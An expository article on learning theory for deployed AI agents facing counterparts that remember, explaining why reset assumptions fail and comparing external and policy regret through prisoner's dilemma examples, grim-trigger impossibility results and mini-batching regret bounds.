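# Counterparts that remember: why reset assumptions fail for deployed AI agents

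## Resets, regret and the counterpart's memory

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps, such as writing code, placing advertisements, answering email or haggling over a price. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to favour the actions that brought the most reward. Reinforcement learning theory models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the states that may follow. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Many of the theory's guarantees limit the agent's regret, which is roughly the difference between the reward the agent received while learning and the reward it would have received from a better course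 of action.

A learner has to try some bad actions to find out that they are bad. The usual guarantees allow for this by assuming that the environment either resets or lets the learner recover. Customers, suppliers and other companies' software agents often do neither. They are counterparts, meaning people, firms or AI systems that an agent deals with repeatedly and that can react to its past conduct. A counterpart may still be responding years later to mistakes the agent made in its first week.

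### Episodes and resets

An episode is one attempt at a task, starting from a reset. A reset restores the same starting situation, with nothing carried over from earlier attempts. This makes attempts comparable and lets developers average over thousands of them. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) finds that most benchmarks for language models and agents still take this form, with short tasks in small closed worlds and no state carried from one task to the next.

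*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the drawback of this convenience with a delivery robot. The robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80, so a test that supplies a new robot for every trip will favour the direct route, which is the right choice for a single trip. But a robot that always goes through the crowd completes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, for a lifetime total of 8,910 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on trip 112 and can continue earning points.

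In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how current agents perform without resets between tasks. Agents worked through benchmark tasks in one session that kept their conversation and files, with up to 20 personal-assistant tasks on a simulated phone or up to 40 repairs to real software projects. Average success barely changed for GPT-5.4, fell by 1.7 percentage points or less for Opus 4.6, and fell by 5.9 points for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Some mistakes carried over between tasks, as when one agent wrote a script that stopped reading a contact list after 130 entries and reused it in later tasks without removing the limit. Scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded in 77.2% of runs, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. This comparison is observational, so the limit may not explain the whole gap.

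Most of what carries over between tasks in these experiments belongs to the agent itself. Other new tests change the world between tasks on a fixed schedule. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 18 simulated environments with 26 unannounced changes, such as a relocated folder or a new permission rule, and fixed the position of every change in advance. An agent can fail to notice such a change but cannot provoke one by behaving badly, as it can with a counterpart.

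### A prisoner's dilemma without a restart

The simplest model of a counterpart with a memory is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player 0. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Repetition changes this because players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains.

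Two strategies that respond to the other player's past moves recur throughout the literature. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player's first defection and then defects forever.

Suppose an agent faces a counterpart that plays grim trigger. The counterpart's move depends only on whether the agent has ever defected, so two states are enough: "trusted", in which the counterpart will cooperate this round, and "distrusted", in which it will defect.

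| State | Agent's move | Agent's payoff | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| trusted | cooperate | 3 | trusted |
| trusted | defect | 5 | distrusted |
| distrusted | cooperate | 0 | distrusted |
| distrusted | defect | 1 | distrusted |

No row leads from "distrusted" back to "trusted".

Whether the agent should cooperate depends on how much it cares about later rounds. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one round later is worth now. Cooperation forever is worth

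3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3 / (1 − γ).

Defection brings 5 at once. After that the best reply is to go on defecting, for 1 a round, because cooperating would bring 0 and repair nothing. This course is worth

5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ / (1 − γ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ / (1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or γ ≥ 1/2. An agent that is still in "trusted" next round faces the same comparison, so if defecting is not better now, it will not be better in any later round. At γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection is worth 14.

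Now drop the discounting and play 1,000 rounds. Steady cooperation earns 3,000. One defection in round one, followed by the best reply, earns 5 + 999 = 1,004. (An agent that knows when the game ends can do slightly better than steady cooperation by defecting in the last round, for 3,002.)

Resets would hide nearly all of this loss. Suppose the same 1,000 rounds were split into 100 episodes of ten, with the counterpart back in "trusted" at the start of each. An agent that uses one episode to find out what defection does earns 14 points in it instead of 30, a loss of 16. Without resets, an agent that tries the same experiment in round one loses 1,996. One-round episodes are worse, because defection then earns 5 every time and training will teach the agent to defect.

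### Two kinds of regret

The most common performance measure in the theory of online learning does not capture the loss of 1,996. The reason is easier to see using losses instead of payoffs, where the loss in a round is 5 minus the payoff. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t after the agent has made the moves x₁ to xₜ. This loss can depend on earlier moves because the counterpart may react to them.

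External regret is the agent's loss minus that of the best fixed action, with the counterpart's observed moves held unchanged:

external regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

Policy regret is the agent's loss minus that of the best fixed action, counting how the counterpart would have reacted to that action:

policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

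Both formulas sum over all rounds, using expected values if the agent randomises. They differ only in the last bracket. In the first formula, the fixed action y replaces the agent's current move but not its history, while in the second it replaces both.

The agent that defected in every round earned 1,004, so its loss is 5,000 − 1,004 = 3,996. The counterpart cooperated once and defected 999 times. If those moves are held fixed, always defecting earns 5 + 999 = 1,004 and always cooperating earns 3. Always defecting is therefore the best fixed action, and the agent's external regret is zero. Policy regret accounts for how the counterpart would have reacted to different actions. Always cooperating would have kept the counterpart in "trusted" and earned 3,000, for a loss of 2,000. The agent's policy regret is therefore 3,996 − 2,000 = 1,996.

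Steady cooperation has zero policy regret but an external regret of 2,000. Its record shows a counterpart that cooperated 1,000 times, and constant defection against that frozen record would have earned 5,000 instead of 3,000. The agent that earned a third as much as the steady cooperator has zero external regret.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret to deal with this. They object that external regret compares the agent with an impossible situation, in which the counterpart reacts to one sequence of moves while the agent secretly plays another. They add that an algorithm can lower its external regret without improving, by finding an action that the counterpart always punishes and playing it repeatedly, so that every alternative would have done as badly in the same rounds. Such an algorithm, they write, is "merely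 learning how to make its competitors look bad." The permanent defector above is an example.

External regret is still a sensible measure when the other side does not react. Arora and colleagues show that the two definitions coincide if the losses in each round depend only on the current move, as they would for an agent betting on the weather. The measure can mislead in games, where the other player may react. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 0.6 and mutual defection pays each 0.2. If both players keep their external regret sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, their average play converges to mutual defection. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each, even though their external regret grows in proportion to the number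 of rounds.

Policy regret is the better measure here, but it is much harder to keep small. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every counterpart with unlimited memory.

### Ergodic and communicating environments

Much of reinforcement learning theory instead makes assumptions about the environment. The strongest common assumption is ergodicity, which means that every policy keeps revisiting every state. A counterpart that takes offence and calms down at random, whatever the agent does, would produce an ergodic environment. Baumann and colleagues show that, except in cyclic cases, one long run under a fixed policy in such an environment yields the same average reward as many separate runs. This property would justify a tester in inferring long-run performance from many short episodes, but the delivery robot lacks it.

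An environment is communicating as long as some course of action leads from any state to any other. Tit-for-tat meets this condition because its two states record whether the agent last cooperated or defected, and a single move takes the agent from either state to the other. The environment isn't ergodic, because an agent that always defects never returns to "trusted", although it could by cooperating. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, explain that a policy can always recover from a poor decision in a communicating environment, while in the wider class they study, called multichain, a decision can commit the process to a worse regime permanently. The best achievable long-run average reward may then depend on the agent's current state. Against grim trigger, it is 3 per round from "trusted" and 1 from "distrusted".

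Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, turned the way back into a number. The diameter D of an environment is the longest expected travel time between two states under the best policy for the trip:

D = max over pairs s ≠ s′ of ( min over policies of the expected number of steps from s to s′ )

Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps counts of the rewards and transitions it has observed and works out which environments are statistically compatible with them. It then picks the most favourable of these and follows the policy that would be best there. When the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled, it recalculates. (Jaksch and colleagues call the stretch between two recalculations an "episode", but nothing restarts.) For an environment with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret after T steps is, with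 probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

Regret here is how much less the agent earned than the best policy would have earned on its own path through the environment. This is closer to policy regret than to external regret because it includes how the environment would have responded to the best policy's actions.

Jaksch and colleagues explain that the bound grows in proportion to D because a learner that tries a poor action may land in a bad part of the environment and need up to D steps to get out. Better algorithms cannot remove the dependence on D altogether. They also prove that for every algorithm there are environments, with at least ten states and ten actions, in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(D · S · A · T).

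With tit-for-tat, the diameter D is 1, but the guarantee still takes many rounds to become useful. With δ = 0.05, the regret bound after 1,000 rounds is about 9,600, although no agent can lose more than 1,000 in that time. The bound falls below the number of rounds only after about 137,000 rounds. It does guarantee that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If a counterpart forgives with a probability of 1% each round, the diameter is 100 and the bound is a hundred times larger.

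With grim trigger, the expected travel time from "distrusted" to "trusted" is infinite under every policy, so D is infinite. The bound is then infinite after any number of rounds and places no limit on regret. The algorithm makes matters worse because it treats an untried action as possibly excellent, so an agent that runs it will eventually defect to see what happens. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, show that in environments with infinite diameter, optimistic algorithms of this family also keep trying to reach unreachable states, and their regret grows linearly.

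Later work has weakened the assumption without dropping it. Fruit and colleagues' remedy does not require the whole environment to have a finite diameter, but the agent must be able to return to its starting state from any state it can reach. They note that this holds in every domain with resets, including episodic problems. It fails for an agent that starts out trusted by a counterpart playing grim trigger, because there is no route back from "distrusted" to "trusted". In these theorems, a reset provides that route, which takes at most ten rounds if episodes last ten rounds.

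Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, replace the diameter with a smaller quantity, the span of the bias, which measures how much more total reward a good starting state is worth than a bad one. Their result covers weakly communicating environments, which may also contain states that every policy eventually leaves for good. "Trusted" is not such a state, because an agent that cooperates stays in it. Yu and Heidt cover the multichain case and prove that their algorithm eventually finds the best policy. But they assume that the learner knows in advance which states can follow which, and they note that one run may not supply data from all relevant parts of the environment, so learning may take several runs. A single agent with a single supplier has only one. Guarantees that don't assume the agent can return to earlier states need something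 else, such as prior knowledge or a mentor to ask.

### How counterparts differ

Few real counterparts follow a strategy as extreme as grim trigger. They differ in how long they remember, whether they forgive, whom they tell and whom they hold responsible, and each of these differences changes the two-state table.

A limited memory helps because the counterpart eventually forgets old offences. In *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization*, Masoumian and Wright (2024) treat a counterpart that reacts only to the last m rounds as a decision process whose states are the possible sequences of m past moves. But Liu and colleagues point out that an early deviation changes what the other side sees and does next, so it can affect play well beyond m rounds even if every player's memory is short. For example, if one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by mistake,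 they will take turns punishing each other indefinitely, even though each remembers only one round.

Forgiveness adds a row that leads back to "trusted". How long that return takes matters, as does what the agent has to do or pay to achieve it. Trust can return long before the counterpart forgets. A buyer may remember a late delivery for a decade but resume normal orders after a month.

A counterpart that talks to others can pass on its distrust of the agent. If the grim counterpart in the example warns nine others like it before they meet the agent, each of them starts in "distrusted". The agent then loses another 2,000 with each over 1,000 rounds, which raises its total loss from 1,996 to 19,996. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, includes a condition of this kind, in which each player sees how its current partner treated third parties in earlier rounds.

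Finally, the table's "distrusted" state assumes that the counterpart recognises the agent from one round to the next. With software, the counterpart may instead blame the company that runs the agent, the developer of the underlying model, or AI agents in general, and an agent that can return under a new name may escape its record. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models a market without persistent identities, where an agent serves a succession of counterparties and can at any point take what they have entrusted to it, which lowers its reputation score. A new identity works as a reset for such an agent, but it does not restore what the counterparties lost.

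## A counterpart that never forgives: two impossibility results

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every counterpart. Their proof uses a counterpart that reacts only to the agent's first move.

### One move that counts forever

Take any learning algorithm and look at its first move. The algorithm has had no feedback yet, so this move is either fixed or random. Let y be a move that it makes with some probability p greater than zero. The counterpart sets the agent's losses by a simple rule:

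- In round 1, every move costs 0.
- From round 2 on, every move costs 1 if the agent's first move was y, and 0 otherwise.

With probability p, the agent opens with y and loses 1 in each of the other T − 1 rounds. Its expected loss is therefore p(T − 1). An agent that played any other action in every round would have lost nothing, so the policy regret is also p(T − 1), which grows linearly with T.

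External regret, however, is zero, because under this rule the agent's current move never affects its current loss. Even an agent that loses 999 of 1,000 rounds could not have done better in any of them by changing its move in that round.

Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and 1,000 rounds. Under any algorithm, at least one action has a probability of 1/2 or more of being played first. If the counterpart punishes that opening, the expected policy regret is at least 0.5 × 999 = 499.5. If the algorithm always opens with that action, the regret is 999.

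This argument works even if the counterpart doesn't know the agent's algorithm. There could be two counterparts, one that never forgives A and one that never forgives B. An agent that plays A first with probability q loses 999q on average against the first and 999(1 − q) against the second. These losses add up to 999 for any q, so the agent must lose at least 499.5 on average against one of the two counterparts. From round 2 on, the agent can tell from its losses which counterpart it has met, but by then the information can't help it.

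The agent's opening move, y, ensures that every alternative would have lost just as much in every later round. This is what Arora and colleagues mean by making competitors look bad.

They also describe a counterpart that defeats EXP3, a widely used algorithm, without singling out the first move. EXP3 keeps a probability for each action and shifts probability away from actions that have done badly. The counterpart copies these calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will play it next. The probabilities converge to equal values, so with two actions EXP3 keeps losing about half a point per round. If the agent had always played the same action, its average loss would have shrunk towards zero, because the copied calculation would have moved probability away from that action.

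Economists reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2010) considered an amended notion of regret that accounts for opponents' reactions, and found that no strategy is guaranteed to eliminate it. In *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2012) found that one "slightly responsive" player is enough to make this goal unattainable.

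Restarting the task does not help if the counterpart's memory survives the restart. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study games in which both players' moves change a shared state and every episode starts from the same state. The opponent can still choose its behaviour based on every policy the agent has used in earlier episodes. For any learner, they construct a game and an opponent that remembers the policy the learner used in the first episode, such that the learner's policy regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. A developer could easily mistake this setting for one with full resets, because everything except the opponent's memory returns to its starting state.

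### Two counterparts with opposite conventions

Arora and colleagues' counterpart hands out losses by an arbitrary rule. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, get a similar result from an ordinary problem of coordination. Their actions are abstract, but a story makes them easier to follow. An agent and a colleague maintain a schedule, which either of them can keep in a spreadsheet or in a calendar. The colleague can also give up on sharing and work alone. The agent's payoffs are:

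| | Colleague uses spreadsheet | Colleague uses calendar | Colleague works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses spreadsheet | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent uses calendar | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent has one of two possible colleagues, and both play grim trigger. The first uses the spreadsheet until the agent uses the calendar, then works alone forever. The second uses the calendar until the agent uses the spreadsheet, then also works alone forever. The agent knows the payoffs but not which colleague it has.

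Against either colleague, an agent that knew the right tool could earn 2 per round indefinitely. But any first move offends one of the two. Let q be the probability that the agent opens with the spreadsheet. Against the first colleague, its long-run average payoff is at most

2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q,

and against the second it is at most

1q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q.

The two limits add up to 3, so they cannot both exceed 3/2. The agent can reach 3/2 against each by tossing a coin once and staying with the result. It then falls short of 2 by an average of 1/2 per round, however well it learns later. In a single run, the outcome is either 2 per round or 1. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that guesses wrong and then plays as well as it can earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 999, for a total of 999 instead of 2,000.

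Loftin and Oliehoek call this shortfall adaptive regret. It is closely related to policy regret, but it compares long-run averages over an infinitely repeated game, and the comparison can include strategies more complicated than a fixed action.

The odds can be much worse than a coin toss. *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) gives an example based on matching pennies, a game in which each side picks heads or tails and the agent wins 1 if the picks differ and loses 1 if they match. The opponent has a secret sequence of heads and tails, and plays at random for the length of that sequence. If the agent's picks match the sequence, the opponent plays tails forever, and the agent can win every round after that. Otherwise the opponent keeps playing at random forever, and the agent averages zero.

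If the sequence is ten picks long, there are 1,024 possibilities. The opponent's random play gives no hints and the agent gets only one attempt, so for any algorithm there is at least one sequence it will play with probability at most 1/1,024. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that knew this sequence could expect to win 990, while one using the algorithm without knowing the sequence could expect to win less than 1.

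### How realistic is permanent punishment?

Loftin and Oliehoek argue that a partner in a joint task might well switch to a worse but safer course of action after an agent fails to behave as expected. This is their defense of grim trigger, a strategy of permanent punishment that they concede may look unrealistic in a cooperative setting.

The colleague who works alone fits this description. Working alone yields 1 whatever the agent does. Suppose the colleague shares the payoffs in the table and, after a surprise, thinks the agent is equally likely to use either tool. Each tool then also yields 1 on average, but has an even chance of yielding 0. A colleague who dislikes risk will prefer to work alone, even without being angry.

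*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a team lead at a software firm spends weeks teaching an AI assistant how to communicate with colleagues. The assistant still sends terse messages under pressure and assigns work unfairly. The colleagues stop telling it about their personal constraints, it does not ask about them, and the team lead eventually abandons it. One invented example is not evidence of how often people abandon assistants. But it suggests that such a decision might last because people who have stopped using an assistant will not see whether it has improved.

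Çelikok and colleagues add that a forgiving partner can have the same effect as grim trigger if the relationship has a fixed end. If trust takes 30 rounds to recover and the contract has 20 left, the agent won't regain it in time.

A permanent switch can also be part of a sensible defence against strangers. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) constructs a population whose members open with a handshake, an agreed series of moves from which each side learns what the other wants. If a newcomer's opening moves do not fit the handshake, a member switches for the rest of the game to a cautious learning rule that protects its own payoff. The members cooperate well with one another and are individually rational by the paper's definition. A newcomer that does not know the handshake is in much the same position as a player that does not know de Farias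 and Megiddo's secret sequence.

An opponent doesn't need a long memory to hold a permanent grudge, either. Liu and colleagues add two signalling moves to the opponent's side of a prisoner's dilemma. The opponent sends one of the signals in round 1, and the signal determines whether it copies the agent's first move in round 2 or does the opposite. From round 3 on, it repeats its own previous move. The opponent never looks back more than one round, yet its behaviour depends permanently on the agent's first move. By choosing the signal to suit the agent's algorithm, the opponent can ensure at least a 1/2 probability that it defects from round 2 on. The agent then averages at most 2.5 per round over those rounds, when a different fixed action would have earned at least 3.

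Organisations can behave this way. A firm might renew its list of excluded suppliers every January by copying last year's list, long after everyone who knew the reasons has left. Arora and colleagues' positive result for counterparts with bounded memory does not cover this case, because it requires the agent's losses to depend only on the agent's own recent moves.

### A counterpart that always forgives

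The second answer to the objection is stronger because it does not rely on permanent punishment. Loftin and Oliehoek's main theorem concerns counterparts that they call open-ended. The definition starts from a set of simple strategies for the agent, such as those that always play the same action. A counterpart is open-ended if, for each of these strategies, the long-run average payoff from switching to it permanently does not depend on what happened before, so no mistake does lasting damage to what the agent can achieve.

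What an open-ended counterpart need not do is forgive within any fixed time. An example is fictitious play, an old learning rule under which a player responds as well as possible to the other side's whole record so far. Suppose that the colleague in the scheduling game follows this rule and that the agent has used the spreadsheet for 1,000 rounds. If the agent changes to the calendar, the colleague will not be sure to follow until the calendar has overtaken the spreadsheet in the record, which takes 1,001 rounds. An agent that tries the calendar for 500 rounds will earn 0 in every one of them and may conclude that it is worthless, although a permanent change would eventually bring 2 per round. The longer the history, the longer a fair test has to be. (De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm comes with a guarantee against "flexible" counterparts, which excludes this behaviour.)

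Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for any learning algorithm, some open-ended counterpart can defeat it. In their game, each side chooses one of N actions, and the agent scores 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. In the proof, they distinguish algorithms that eventually settle on one action from those that never stop switching.

Against an algorithm that settles on one action, the counterpart starts by choosing at random, which gives the agent an average reward of 1/N per round whatever it does. By some round the agent has almost certainly settled, and at least one of the N actions has a probability of at most 1/N of being the one it settles on. After that round, the counterpart rewards this neglected action by playing it whenever the agent has just played it, and otherwise keeps choosing at random. Committing to the neglected action would yield 1 per round in the long run, but an agent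 that has settled on another action sees the same random behaviour as before and has no reason to resume exploring.

An algorithm that keeps exploring would find the neglected action, so the counterpart needs a different strategy. Each time the agent switches to a new action, the counterpart works out how long the agent is likely to stay with it. The counterpart chooses at random for that long, then starts to match the agent's action. If the agent tests actions for 10 rounds, then 20, then 40, the matching would begin in round 11 of the first test, round 21 of the second and round 41 of the third. Every action is worth 1 per round to an agent that stays with it, but this agent always leaves too early to find out. Longer tests do not help, because the counterpart waits longer before matching.

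If the algorithm is randomised, the counterpart can predict the change only with high probability. It therefore halves the chance of error it allows from one test to the next, so that the total chance of ever making an error stays below a small number δ.

Some algorithms fall into neither group, for instance one that tosses a coin at the start to decide whether it will ever settle. Let γ be the probability that the algorithm never settles when it faces a random counterpart. The counterpart built for settlers causes a regret of at least (N − 2)/N − γ − δ, and the one built for explorers causes at least γ · ((N − 1)/N − δ). If γ is small the first number is large, and if γ is large the second is. Loftin and Oliehoek balance the two and obtain a lower limit for every algorithm:

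adaptive regret ≥ ½ · ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

This rounds the proven result down slightly. With x = (N − 2)/N − δ, the proof gives x²/(1 + x), which is larger than x²/2 because x is less than 1. The table shows the limits when δ is close to zero. The best available payoff is 1 per round.

| Number of actions | Algorithm that settles | Algorithm that never stops switching | Any algorithm, as the theorem states it | Any algorithm, from the proof |
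|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.056 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.320 | 0.356 |
| very many | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The general result is weak with three actions, since it allows an agent to earn up to about 92% of the best payoff. With ten actions the limit is about 64%. An algorithm that always settles does much worse than either figure suggests, because with ten actions it can earn only about 0.2 per round.

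Loftin and Oliehoek also consider a more lenient measure, since perhaps an agent shouldn't lose marks for an early mistake it couldn't avoid. This measure compares the agent with what a strategy could still earn after the worst possible history. Under it, the scheduling example no longer counts against the agent. Once the colleague works alone, no strategy earns more than 1, so an agent that averages 3/2 beats the benchmark by 1/2. But the theorem's limit still applies, because against an open-ended counterpart the past never changes what a strategy can earn in the long run, which makes the lenient measure equal to the strict one.

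The theorem has a gap. For algorithms that may or may not settle, the counterpart's prediction may be uncomputable, because simulating the agent until it changes might take forever. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm can avoid regret against every computable open-ended counterpart. The gap does not cover algorithms that are certain to keep exploring, including de Farias and Megiddo's own, because the prediction is computable for them.

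### What the theorems leave possible

Both results show that for every algorithm there is a counterpart against which it does badly, so no guarantee can cover every counterpart, or even every open-ended one. Which counterpart that is depends on the algorithm, and each of the two grim colleagues is easy to work with for an agent that happens to start with the right tool. The theorems do not show that an agent will do badly with the people and firms it is likely to meet, few of whom will have designed their behaviour around its learning algorithm. A developer who knows that nine colleagues out of ten use the spreadsheet can have the agent start with it and expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 per round in the long run.

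Such knowledge has to come from somewhere. It is not enough to know that the counterparts are sensible. Loftin and colleagues assume that every member of a population keeps its external regret low against any partner and that any two members cooperate well with each other. They show that an agent still cannot be sure of cooperating with such a population without prior information, because its conventions may be arbitrary. An agent that has first observed members dealing with one another can do better. It imitates them for the opening rounds, long enough to learn what its counterpart wants, and then commits to a course of action to which the counterpart's best response is good for the counterpart. (The guarantee concerns the counterpart's payoff, on the reasoning that in practical joint tasks the agent will usually benefit as well.)

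The amount of observation this takes rises steeply with the length of the imitation phase. With two actions, two types of counterpart and five rounds of imitation, the error bound that Çelikok and colleagues give falls below 0.1 only after about 36 million recorded interactions. This is a worst-case figure, and real conventions may be much easier to learn. But imitating a member for 1,000 rounds would put a factor of 2²⁰⁰², a 603-digit number, into the same bound.

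The approach also depends on the assumption about external regret, which limits how long a counterpart can keep punishing the agent at its own expense. In the scheduling game, a colleague with the same payoffs as the agent would violate this assumption by working alone forever while the agent always uses the calendar, because the colleague would forgo 1 per round. Çelikok and colleagues note that if members cooperate with one another but need not meet this condition, they may punish a single wrong move for the rest of the game. The agent would then have to imitate them perfectly throughout.

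Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting counterparts to reactions that make sense given what they believe about the agent. A colleague who is certain that the agent will use the spreadsheet has no reason to prepare a grim-trigger response, since always using the spreadsheet is simpler and works as well. A colleague who thinks both tools are equally likely does have reason to adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek leave finding algorithms with guarantees under such assumptions to later work. Much of the work on policy regret instead restricts the counterpart's memory, as *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* does for its positive results. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) likewise assumes an adversary that responds only to the agent's last m policies, by a fixed rule.

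## Counterparts whose memory fades: guarantees and their price

If a counterpart forgets, the agent can recover from a mistake by behaving differently until the counterpart no longer remembers it. Most positive results about policy regret rely on this. Each holds only for a particular kind of forgetting, and many give only weak guarantees unless the interaction is very long.

### Waiting for the counterpart to forget

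A memory-bounded counterpart's reaction depends only on the current round and the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues handle such counterparts with a method called mini-batching. The agent divides the rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and repeats a single action throughout each block. At the end of the block, it passes the average loss to an ordinary learning algorithm such as EXP3, which treats the block as a single round and picks the action for the next block.

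Tit-for-tat, for which m = 1, shows why this helps. An algorithm that compares single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma will learn to defect. Over blocks of ten rounds, the average payoffs favour cooperation:

| Agent's previous block | Cooperates for ten rounds | Defects for ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| cooperated | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| defected | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The first round of each block still reflects the previous block, but the other nine outweigh it.

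The bound on policy regret has three terms. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the ordinary algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J). With T/τ blocks, its regret in block averages is at most R(T/τ), which makes τR(T/τ) in rounds. This compares the agent with one that plays a fixed action y in every block but starts each block with the agent's own history. Policy regret calls for a comparison with an agent that has played y from the beginning. The two comparisons can differ only in the first m rounds of a block, because after that the counterpart remembers nothing except y. Each of those rounds contributes at most 1, so all the blocks together add at most Tm/τ. A last, incomplete block adds at most τ. Hence

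policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Short blocks increase the second term because the counterpart has to forget more often, while long blocks increase the first because the algorithm receives fewer results to learn from. For k actions, EXP3 guarantees R(J) = √(7Jk ln k), which makes the first term √(7k ln k) · √(Tτ). If τ grows as T^(1/3), the first two terms both grow as T^(2/3). The average regret per round then shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. When the agent chooses from a continuous range and the losses are convex, Arora and colleagues' bound grows as T^(4/5), and halving the average takes 32 times as many rounds.

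### How long the relationship has to last

Take two actions and a counterpart that remembers ten rounds. Arora and colleagues recommend a block length of (7k ln k)^(−1/3) · T^(1/3), which an agent can use without knowing m. The bound then works out as follows:

| | One million rounds | One billion rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Block length τ | 47 | 469 |
| Cost of learning, τR(T/τ) | 21,400 | 2.1 million |
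| Cost of waiting, Tm/τ | 212,800 | 21.3 million |
| Bound on policy regret | 234,200 | 23.5 million |
| Bound per round | 0.23 | 0.023 |

In the prisoner's dilemma above, payoffs span 5 points, so 0.23 corresponds to about 1.2 points per round, more than half the difference in payoff between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The bound is a worst case, and a real agent may do much better, but the bound guarantees no more than this after a million rounds.

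Most of the bound comes from waiting, so longer blocks should lower it. An agent that knows m = 10 can choose τ to minimise the bound. Blocks of about 345 rounds reduce it to 0.087 per round after a million rounds, and blocks of about 3,450 rounds reduce it to 0.0087 per round after a billion.

Few people or firms interact for that many rounds. At one round per day, a million rounds would take more than 2,700 years. A buyer and a supplier who trade one order per working day need ten years to reach 2,500 rounds. The recommended blocks would then be about six rounds long, shorter than the counterpart's memory, so the theorem would not apply. With blocks chosen for m = 10, it would apply but allow average regret as high as 0.66.

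The theorem measures both the length of the relationship, T, and the counterpart's memory, m, in rounds. At one round per second, software gets through a million rounds in 12 days, but a counterpart that remembers the last week has m = 604,800. When the agent knows m and chooses the best block length, the bound per round depends only on the ratio T/m. With two actions, it falls below 0.1 once the relationship has lasted about 67,000 times as long as the counterpart's memory. This takes 47 days for a memory of one minute and more than 180 years for a memory of one day, however often the agent and the counterpart interact.

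### Why the rate cannot be improved

Arora and colleagues did not know whether any algorithm could beat T^(2/3). *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that even a very simple counterpart can force this rate. The counterpart adds 1 to the agent's loss each time the agent changes its action, as a supplier might charge for rewriting a contract, so it needs to remember only one round.

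Apart from this fee, the losses of both actions rise and fall together in a random walk, and one action is always better by a gap of T^(−1/3). An agent that stays with one action sees only the random walk, so it can learn about the gap only by switching. With a million rounds, the gap is 0.01 and the agent needs on the order of 10,000 switches to detect it, each of which adds 1 to its loss. If it doesn't switch that often, it may play the worse action for most of the million rounds and lose an extra 0.01 each time, which also adds up to about 10,000. Both amounts grow as T^(2/3).

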